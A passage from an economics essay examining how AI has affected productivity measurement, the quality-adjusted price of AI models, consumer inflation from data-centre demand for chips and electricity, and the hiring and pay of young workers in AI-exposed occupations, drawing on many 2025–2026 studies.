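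This agrees with Nordhaus's finding that relative prices rose where productivity grew slowly, and with the fall in cotton prices. But comparisons between industries miss national effects just as comparisons between towns do. Under a 2% inflation target, workers gain mainly through higher nominal pay, which a study of producer prices doesn't measure.

Part of the pattern may also come from the statistics themselves. To find out how much an industry has produced, statisticians usually divide its revenue by a price index:

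output = revenue / price index

Suppose revenue and hours worked stay the same in two industries, while true prices, adjusted for better quality, fall by 10% in both. Statisticians record the full 10% fall in one industry but only a 4% fall in the other. Measured productivity then rises by about 11% in the first and 4% in the second, although true productivity rose by about 11% in both.

Errors in measuring prices seem to be common. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) found that where technology changed quickly, consumer prices rose less than the producer and import prices of similar goods. This suggests that the producer indices missed improvements in quality. They estimate that official figures understate productivity growth in durable goods by 1.7 percentage points. Studies that rely on producer prices may therefore understate how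 much cheaper new technology has made goods.

Nearly all productivity growth in American manufacturing since 1987 came from a few computer-related industries, as officially measured by multifactor productivity. This compares output with all the inputs used, including machines and materials. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual percent change in multifactor productivity growth* gives 20.2% a year for computer makers between 1992 and 2004, and 6.1% between 2004 and 2016. After 12 years, the same inputs produce nine times as much at the earlier rate and twice as much at the later one. Growth fell from 17.8% to 1.3% a year for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components.

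Households spend little on computers, so the boom could raise real wages more by lowering costs at firms that used computers than by making computers cheaper for households. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, thought this was happening. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), he believed that information technology allowed faster growth and lower unemployment without higher inflation, and this helped persuade the Fed not to raise interest rates in 1996. The fall in inflation over the decade is consistent with his view, but a single boom in one country isn't enough evidence to tell how much of that fall was due to computers.

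Slower price rises may be bad news for some workers, as a recent case shows. The average American tariff, a tax on imports, rose from 2.5% to 10% after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that industries whose costs rose because of tariffs also had faster productivity growth, which offset much of the effect on consumer prices (Reuters, *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact*, 2026). Firms had kept their output steady while using fewer hours of work, so some workers lost hours or jobs.

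The Boston economists consider several explanations, including investment in labour-saving equipment and the closure of firms that depended on expensive imports. Cost pressure may therefore have caused some of the productivity growth. Other Federal Reserve research has found that firms passed much of the cost of the tariffs on to consumers, so the size of the offset is uncertain.

### How sales respond to lower prices

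Whether automation destroys jobs in an industry depends on how much more customers buy when its prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity sold when the price falls by 1%. If labour is a product's only cost and the whole saving reaches buyers, a 1% cut in the labour needed per unit lowers the price by 1%. The industry then needs more hours of work if the elasticity is above 1, and fewer if it is below 1.

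The elasticity can change as a product becomes cheaper. In the next example, a small town buys one more shirt a week for every dollar the price falls. Workers earn $10 an hour throughout, and labour is the only cost of a shirt.

| Hours of work per shirt | Price | Shirts sold | Total hours of work | Shirts an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $90 | 10 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 7 | $70 | 30 | 210 | 0.14 |
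| 5 | $50 | 50 | 250 | 0.20 |
| 3 | $30 | 70 | 210 | 0.33 |
| 1 | $10 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |

At $90, a 1% price cut raises sales by 9%, because few people could afford shirts before. At $10, it raises them by only about 0.1%, because most people already have enough. Better machines therefore create jobs until the price falls to $50 and destroy them after that. Workers' pay buys more shirts in every row, including those where shirtmakers are losing their jobs.

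The economist James Bessen uses this mechanism to explain the history of American textile jobs. During the nineteenth century, machines removed about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet there were about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and they bought much more as the price fell. By the twentieth century people had plenty of cloth, so further price cuts increased sales only a little and textile jobs began to disappear. Bessen found that jobs in steel and car manufacturing rose and fell in a similar way.

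Besides rising demand, jobs grew because the American population became about six times as large between 1830 and 1900, and because factories took over work that people had done at home. Growing sales also may not help the workers whom machines replace, as happened with the British handloom weavers.

With robots, the break-even elasticity also depends on how easily firms can replace workers. In the model that Graetz (2015), in *Robots at Work*, presented with an early version of the study of 17 countries, cheaper robots increase hours of work in an industry only if

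ε > σ

where ε measures how readily buyers switch to the industry's products when they become cheaper relative to others, and σ how readily firms switch from workers to robots when robots become cheaper. If AI is a very close substitute for the people in a trade, σ is high, and even a large rise in sales may not save their jobs. In their national calculation, Acemoglu and Restrepo set the elasticity between the products of different industries at 1, which is too low for extra sales to make up for the jobs that robots take.

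AI may therefore have opposite effects on jobs in two trades even if it lowers their prices equally. Most households need one tax return a year and would not buy a second at half the price. But many people who can't afford a lawyer might pay for advice on a lease or a divorce if it cost much less. Lawyers could then have more work for a time, if clients still needed a person to do part of that work.

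## What has happened to prices since 2022

AI can make tax returns and legal advice cheaper only if AI itself becomes cheap and firms pass the savings on. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI of any given ability has become much cheaper. There is far weaker evidence that firms now charge less for what they make with it. Meanwhile, American households pay more for laptops and power because companies building data centres have bought so many memory chips and use so much electricity.

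### The price of AI itself

Developers who build products on an AI model pay its owner by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than the average word. AI companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, and instead bring out a better model at a similar price. Anyone who tracks each model's price will therefore miss most of the fall in the price of a given capability, just as ordinary price indices missed most of the fall in the price of light.

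Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates the quality-adjusted price of AI, which is the price of a constant level of capability. The study collects 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. It also estimates how capable models are from their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. About 500 models have both a price and a capability score, and for these Zhu fits the equation

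log price = α + β × capability + month effect

where β measures how much more a more capable model costs. The month effect is the part of the price level that capability does not explain, so changes in it show how the price of a given capability moves over time. These changes equal the growth in the average list price minus the value of the improvement in the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026 they came to

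0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51

a year in logarithms, which is a fall of about 40% a year. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, so the whole fall came from better models. An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7% a year.

The fall was uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. Over the eleven months to December 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell by 56%. From January to July 2026 it did not fall, and the central estimate is a 5% rise. Chips became much more expensive in those months, which may have kept AI companies from undercutting one another, but the data would look the same if there had been no cheap new model for a few months.

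The 40% figure also depends on how well benchmarks measure capability. Zhu used ten benchmarks to place old and new models on one scale and found that six of them gave suspicious results, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the distances between them, which lowers the estimated fall to 29% a year, with a margin of error that includes zero. With all ten benchmarks and a different statistical treatment, the estimate is 59%.

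### Why other estimates are much larger

Researchers at Epoch AI find much faster falls. Their *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with the size of the fall varying widely by task. Zhu puts the range in that research at nine- to 900-fold a year.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026, with Luke Emberson) measures the cost of reaching a given score on a test, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. This cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18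 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is about fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium for it.

A simplified example shows why the methods disagree. Last year a market had three models, and the price doubled with each step in capability. This year the prices of those three have not changed, and two new models are on sale.

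| Model | Capability | Price last year | Price this year | Last year's price for that capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| C | 3 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| D (new) | 3 | – | $1 | $4 |
| E (new) | 4 | – | $4 | $8 |

An index that follows each model's own price shows no change. An index like Zhu's compares the price of each of the five models with what its capability would have cost last year, and shows an average fall of about 34%. Epoch AI follows the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level. At level 3, the cheapest model is now D instead of C, so the price has fallen by 75%.

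Epoch AI's figures are a better guide than the average to how quickly AI could undercut workers. An employer deciding whether software can take over a task needs to know only the price of the cheapest model that can do it, and that price limits what a person competing with the model can earn. The average is more useful for measuring the prices buyers in general face.

Choosing the cheapest model explains only part of the gap. In Zhu's data, with capability levels fixed as of January 2025, the lowest price fell by 37% a year among models of above-median capability and by 57% among the top quarter. Roodman's estimate starts two years earlier, uses one test at a time and accounts for models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's index also gives every listing equal weight, including models that hardly anyone buys. For 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that prices fell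 by 86% a year with equal weights and by 95% with weights based on use. The second figure is a more than twentyfold fall, so the two approaches may differ much less for the models people use.

A task can become more expensive even when the price per token falls. If a token costs half as much but a model that reasons at length uses three times as many, the task costs 50% more. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not show that it had fallen. One version of Zhu's index fell and two rose, but none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu also had to apply to earlier months. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study, so they neither confirm nor contradict the thirteenfold fall.

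Roodman's figure also has weaknesses. It measures the cost of answering test questions, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a firm using AI for real work also pays for failed attempts, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall more slowly. Another noted that AI companies are making large losses, so their investors are covering part of the cost. Prices could rise if the investors stopped, even if the technology kept improving.

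### Prices in industries that use AI

A firm that spends little on AI saves little when AI gets cheaper. Larger savings have to come from work that AI takes over or speeds up.

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) looks for an effect of AI on prices in 61 American industries. Highfill and Samuels are economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. They used a Census Bureau survey to identify the industries that used AI most, then compared how prices changed in those industries and in the others after the start of 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes, so a permanent difference between the two groups does not affect the result.

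| Average yearly growth in output prices | 1997–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| 50 other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2.3 points |

Output prices in AI-intensive industries grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the comparison with other industries predicts. They still rose faster than they had before 2022. The gap opened because prices in the other industries rose so quickly during the inflation after the pandemic.

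Highfill and Samuels also trace price growth to its sources. The calculation weights the growth in the price of each input by that input's share of revenue, and subtracts productivity growth:

growth in output price = sum of (input's share × growth in its price) − productivity growth

The next table divides the 2.3-point gap in this way. The productivity row is the part that the inputs leave unexplained.

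| Source | Contribution to the gap, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Labour | −1.13 |
| Materials | −0.19 |
| Energy | 0.00 |
| Purchased services | +0.18 |
| Capital | +0.98 |
| Productivity | −2.12 |
| Output price | −2.28 |

Labour and materials both held prices down by statistically significant amounts. The estimated effect of capital is too imprecise to rely on, but if the estimate is right, it cancels most of the saving on labour. Capital's share in these accounts is the revenue left after a firm has paid its workers and suppliers, so it includes profit. Owners may therefore have kept much of what firms saved on labour, while customers benefited mainly from higher productivity.

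The study also found that labour's share of revenue fell by 0.9 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries and rose by 0.2 points a year in the others. Relative to other industries, the share going to graduates fell by 0.7 points a year, and the share going to workers without a degree fell by 0.4 points. The larger fall for graduates is consistent with AI taking over office work.

The 1.13-point effect of labour on prices fits that explanation less well. Workers without a degree account for 0.71 points of it, although they receive less than a tenth of revenue in AI-intensive industries. Their effect on prices in those industries was almost the same as before 2022, but it more than doubled in the other industries, at a time when restaurants, shops and warehouses were short of staff. Much of the apparent saving on labour in AI-intensive industries may therefore reflect a surge in pay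 in other industries.

The result for productivity is more encouraging. By the same accounting, productivity growth rose from about 0.8% to 2.0% a year in the AI-intensive industries and fell from 0.5% to −0.4% in the others. More than half of the increase in the gap comes from the improvement in the industries that used AI. But that improvement is based on only 11 industries over two years, so unusually good years in one or two of them could account for a lot of it.

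The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the whole gap. ChatGPT came out eleven months into the two-year period, so any AI that lowered prices in 2022 was mostly older AI, such as software that forecasts demand. When Highfill and Samuels instead sorted industries by their use of AI in 2018, the gap was slightly larger, at 2.4 points. That suggests something else about these industries may have protected them from the inflation of 2022. They do not claim that AI caused the difference. They also gave every industry equal weight, whatever its size, so the result does not measure how much consumer prices changed.

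### A study that finds higher inflation

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The study combines AI patents, investment, the use of AI-related equipment and data-centre activity into a quarterly index. Using this index, it estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, and more towards the end of the period. It also finds that, after late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries whose work consists largely of analysing and processing information, which AI can help with.

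The first result is weak evidence that AI caused the inflation. AI investment grew for most of the period, and inflation was low for years and then jumped after the pandemic, so the two would move together even if neither affected the other. The detailed results are more plausible, because the link is strong for AI equipment and data centres and absent for patents, as one would expect if AI has so far raised prices through companies' spending on building it.

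The two studies' conflicting results for industries may have the same cause. For example, a haulage company and a law firm might both use no AI, but the haulage company's prices would jump with the cost of fuel and then settle, while the law firm's would rise later and more slowly.

| Yearly price rise | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage company | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| Law firm | 2% | 4% | 4% |

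Between the first period and 2022, the law firm's inflation rises by 5 points less than the haulage company's. Between 2022 and 2024, it rises by 8 points more. A researcher who treated the law firm as the AI user would conclude from the first comparison that AI lowers prices and from the second that it raises them. Highfill and Samuels compare 2022 and 2023 with earlier years, while Abo-Zaid looks at the period after late 2022, so the end of the pandemic inflation could have pushed their estimates in opposite directions. This may not fully explain the difference, because Abo-Zaid found a similar result with several samples.

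The studies also measure different things. Highfill and Samuels measure the AI use that firms reported, while Abo-Zaid measures the kind of work an industry does, whether or not its firms have adopted AI. Reported use bears more directly on whether AI makes products cheaper. Abo-Zaid also cites research by Borowski and colleagues on European industries, in which greater AI adoption was associated with lower producer-price inflation.

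Other evidence suggests that any price cuts have been small. In the Banque de France survey, only 1% of firms using generative AI said it had lowered their prices. Carollo and colleagues, whose analysis dates mostly from June 2026, found that US productivity growth had picked up mainly for reasons that predate generative AI, and that most American firms were still using AI lightly or not at all. Most firms therefore had not yet made savings from AI that they could pass on to customers.

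### Memory chips, software and electricity

The price increases from building AI are much easier to see. In *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*, Rugaber (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. Data centres use the same kinds of memory chip as laptops, phones and games consoles, and manufacturers cannot quickly make more. Economists at JPMorgan Chase estimated that some memory chips would cost up to five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024. In June 2026, Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15–25%. One top MacBook model went from $1,699 to $1,999.

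The increases extend well beyond computer memory. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) lists several categories in which prices rose faster in the first half of 2026 than at any time since records began.

| Category | Rise over 12 months | Records begin |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other components (producer price) | 26.0% | 1984 |
| Computers and related equipment (producer price) | 7.8% | 1995 |
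| Application software (producer price) | 8.5% | 1998 |
| Engineering for power stations and electricity grids (producer price) | 7.3% | 2009 |
| Software and accessories (consumer price) | 14.5% | 1977 |

The price of switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, also rose by more than 10%. Some of the extra money may go to engineers and other workers whose skills have become scarce.

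American tariffs rose at about the same time, so some of the increases might have nothing to do with AI. In *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (2026), Mehrotra and Michael Waugh separate the two effects by looking at video and computer equipment, which has largely escaped tariffs. The consumer price of this equipment rose by 12.2% in the year to July 2026, whereas it fell by 6.5% a year between 2015 and 2019.

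That equipment makes up 2.4% of the core PCE price index, which covers what American consumers buy except food and energy and which the Federal Reserve follows closely. The swing from a 6.5% fall in its price to a 12.2% rise adds about 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, which stood at 3.3%. About a third of this effect comes from the price no longer falling as it usually did. Mehrotra estimates that tariffs added a further 0.2 to 0.4 points.

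Goldman Sachs reached a similar total by adding up AI's effects on the prices of electronics, software and electricity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman*, reports that the bank estimated in May 2026 that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation over the past year. Its estimate for the core consumer price index (CPI) was 0.1 points, because that index gives less weight to software and electronics. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, these estimates amount to $50 to $150.

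*AI加剧美国通胀？*, an article by 杨 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports a later Goldman estimate that put the effect on core PCE inflation at just over 0.2 percentage points, rising to 0.5 by the end of 2026. Goldman expected higher memory prices to add at most 0.01 to 0.09 points in other rich countries, mainly because the affected products have a smaller weight in their price indices. Part of the difference between the United States and other countries therefore comes from how statisticians weight the indices.

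The software figures probably overstate the loss to consumers, because the PCE index counts the whole of a software price increase as inflation even if the product has improved. Microsoft raised the monthly price of its personal Office subscription by 30% in January 2025, when it added an AI assistant, and Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% that August. Customers who value the new features get something extra for part of the increase, but those who never use them and cannot buy the old version are worse off by the full amount.

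Electricity is harder to do without. American electricity production was flat for more than a decade, then rose by 2.5% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, largely because of data centres. Lichtenberg reported in May 2026 that consumers were paying 4.6% more for electricity than a year earlier. Data centres are only one reason for the increase, but Goldman found a much larger effect than the national average in some states served by PJM, which operates the grid in a region with many data centres. Poorer households lose most because they spend a larger share of their budget on electricity.

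The build-out could also affect housing, which costs most households far more than electronics. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that data centres push up the cost of construction inputs and may attract money that would otherwise finance homes. Housing investment has been shrinking as a share of the American economy. High interest rates explain part of the decline, and nobody has yet measured how much AI contributes. If fewer new homes lead to higher rents, the increase could cost workers more than dearer laptops do.

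### The overall effect so far

AI has probably raised American consumer prices by a few tenths of a percentage point in 2026. Carollo and colleagues conclude that price increases for data-centre equipment and software have been large enough to raise overall inflation. The Minneapolis Fed describes lower prices from firms' use of AI as "possible, not yet evident".

By a rough calculation, that opposite effect could have lowered inflation by about 0.4 points a year in 2022 and 2023, roughly as much as the build-out raised it in 2026. This assumes that AI caused the entire 2.3-point gap that Highfill and Samuels found, and that the 11 AI-intensive industries account for 18% of household spending, which is their share of the 61 industries by number. The first assumption is very generous, given the timing and the pandemic. Even so, a modest saving across many services could outweigh a large price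 rise for a few electronic goods.

The costs have reached consumers faster than the savings. Companies have to buy chips and power before they can run AI, and the firms that use it then need time to change how they work. The memory shortage began in early 2025 and took about a year and a half to raise the price of Apple's laptops. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management told clients that manufacturers had passed on only some of their higher costs, so consumer prices may rise further.

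Federal Reserve officials disagree about how much this matters. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, wrote in November 2025 that AI would be an important force for lower inflation. New York Fed president John Williams argued that the Fed should not overlook the effect of AI demand if it lasts. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed warned in October 2026 that this demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up, according to *SF Fed president* (Brown and Irwin, 2026). The longer the shortage lasts, the more likely the Fed is to raise interest rates, which would make mortgages and other loans more expensive.

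For decades, computers were the standard example of a product getting cheaper while pay rose. Thomas Carroll of the investment bank Stifel calculated that in 2026 the prices of technology goods were rising faster than wages for the first time in 65 years, so an hour of work buys less of them than it did a year earlier. If chipmakers catch up with demand, these goods will stop adding to inflation, but the $1,999 laptop will still cost $1,999 until cheaper memory and competition bring its price down.

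## What has happened to wages and hiring since 2022

AI has so far barely changed what employers pay their staff. But American firms have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs AI can help with, such as programming and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Freelancers agree a new price for each job, and on one large platform the earnings of those most exposed to AI fell within months of ChatGPT's release.

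### Young workers in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month in ADP's payroll records. The study first appeared in August 2025 and has since been extended to June 2026. It uses the same firms throughout, so the results aren't affected when ADP gains or loses customers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure an occupation's exposure to AI using ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. If four of an occupation's ten equally important tasks count fully and two count half, its exposure is 50%. They then sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

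Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The study's main result is that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown by 10% there too (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

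The table shows what happened for every 100 people aged 22 to 25 who worked at these firms in November 2022. The 19% figure is not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

| Jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups of occupations | 57 | 51 |
| Three least exposed groups | 43 | 47 |
| All | 100 | 98 |

If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a less exposed occupation instead, employment falls in one row and rises in the other, and both changes widen the gap. Young people still did worse than older workers. Employment of 35- to 40-year-olds at the same firms grew by 11%.

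Firms reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. A hiring slowdown shows up quickly in this age group because people age out of it after four years, even if they keep their jobs. A general slowdown could therefore look like an effect of AI on the young. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where starting ages differ less between exposed and unexposed jobs.

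Employment growth also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its AI model Claude hand tasks over to it or work on them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where people more often worked with the AI.

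### Pay in the same payroll records

Base pay, adjusted for inflation, followed much the same path in exposed and less exposed jobs. But an average can hide a pay cut when firms hire fewer people. Suppose a firm has ten young employees, five new ones on $20 an hour and five with more experience on $26. If it then has only two new ones, average pay rises by about 6%, even though nobody has had a raise.

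Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure for young hires, but it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older hires.

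Employers' reluctance to cut pay could explain why hiring changed and pay didn't. Pay may also appear unchanged because AI raises it in some jobs and lowers it in others. If software takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining work needs more skill and may pay better, but if it takes over the difficult judgements, more people can do the job and pay may fall. The data also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the jobs most exposed to AI, so some falls in pay may not show up.

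### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring, so critics have suggested that it explains the fall in young people's employment. Others blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, or poor schooling during the pandemic. The table shows how the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for these explanations, using firms with records back to 2018.

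| Other differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates make almost no difference because the occupations they affect most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rate rises, which mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs in 2022.

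Education is the more serious problem. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of anything else that hurt graduates. If employers were hiring fewer graduates for another reason, the lower estimate is better. But AI may reduce demand for graduates because it can do what they learned at university, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

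*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) points to an earlier start. In the ADP records, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work survived the lockdowns better. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 or so reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by late 2022. The end of that gain can't easily explain the other 17, since the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

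The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey, than in the ADP sample. It was 2 points rather than 13, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, but differ mostly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes to the survey's weights explain part of the difference. The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole American economy, though the evidence for a decline in young people's office jobs is stronger.

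According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain. A review published by Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim harm to particular groups.

### Danish firms that use AI

Measures of exposure show which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms use it. In Denmark, researchers can link surveys about AI to official records of everyone's job and pay.

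*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, journalism and office work. Earnings and hours changed by almost the same amount for people who used chatbots as for similar people who did not. The margin of error rules out an average effect of more than 2%, up or down, two years after ChatGPT's release. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains in productivity earned no more. Most workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year, so pay had time to change.

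One reason is that chatbots saved little time. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3% and found that workers received little of it as higher pay. If employers had passed on a quarter of it, pay would have risen by less than 1%, too little for the study to distinguish from zero. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other workers. These users were too few to raise the average, and people often change jobs to earn more, with or without AI.

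Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs or hiring more than other workplaces. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms replaced beginners with chatbots. AI could still have contributed to the fall if firms delayed hiring because they expected to use it later, or if firms without AI lost customers to those that had it.

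*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) does find an effect on jobs at firms that use AI. It compares employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with the path each firm had followed in 2021 and 2022. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11% further behind their earlier path than similar firms without AI. A firm can fall behind its path and still grow. For example, a firm that started with 50 employees and was heading for 60 is about 12% behind if it reaches 53.

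The adopters fell behind by 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers. They hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and adoption did not affect their wages.

The two Danish studies agree on pay but disagree on jobs. Timing explains part of the disagreement, because the employment gap that Bonin and colleagues found was only about 6% after two years and then grew. The first study also covered only 11 occupations and counted workplaces as adopters if they encouraged chatbot use. Neither study can rule out that firms adopting AI differed in other ways. Two years is a short time to judge a small firm's path, and a firm may buy AI because it plans to stop growing.

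So far, these firms employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, said this suggested that people the firms would otherwise have hired had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

### Senior staff, job searches and graduates

Beginners can become a smaller share of a firm's staff without losing any jobs. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 154 million employment records from 41 countries to study the foreign branches of companies that adopt AI. A decision to adopt AI made at headquarters is less likely to reflect one branch's hiring problems. The junior share of staff fell at these branches relative to others, mainly because they employed more senior people. If a branch goes from 40 juniors and 60 seniors to 40 and 70,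 the junior share drops from 40% to 36%. That still means fewer openings for beginners than the same growth would once have brought, but it is milder than replacement.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that US unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and take three months to find another, about 3% are out of work at any time. If the search takes four months, the share rises to about 4%.

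Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect as a new class of graduates entered the labour market in the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. A broader unemployment rate, which included those who wanted a job but were not searching, was almost two percentage points higher but did not rise significantly either. Both studies could be right, because graduates who can't find work in an exposed occupation may take another job and no longer count as unemployed.

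An effect of AI is most plausible among programmers. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that growth in programming-intensive jobs slowed sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared. These jobs had been growing by just under 5% a year, and The Decoder reports that the rate has nearly halved since. A slowdown in the industries that employ programmers does not explain the change. There are still more of these jobs than before, so AI may have slowed the occupation's growth without shrinking it.

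Company executives do not report large job losses. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives, who said AI would have little net effect on employment in the near term, with larger cuts at larger firms. In Denmark, by contrast, only small firms fell behind. The American executives also said AI's benefits came more from new products and higher sales than from lower costs. Firms using AI this way have less reason to cut jobs.

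By contrast, Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that industries using AI heavily had shifted towards younger and less educated workers. Their data end in 2023, when few firms used AI, and the result weakened when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. An industry can also hire more young people overall while hiring fewer young programmers.

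Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effects on the American labour market have been small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later.

### A study that finds slower pay growth

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds the reverse of the payroll studies. Across American occupations, pay growth was 6.5 percentage points lower for each additional unit on the paper's scale of AI exposure. Employment growth showed no significant relationship with exposure. The paper interprets this as AI lowering pay before it leads to layoffs.

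Its own check weakens that interpretation. Between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, pay was already growing 3.9 points more slowly in the exposed occupations, on the same scale. Exposed jobs also tend to pay more. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* finds an employment-weighted correlation of about 0.49 between exposure and pay. Staff shortages in restaurants, shops and warehouses after the pandemic would have made pay in better-paid office jobs lag behind even without AI.

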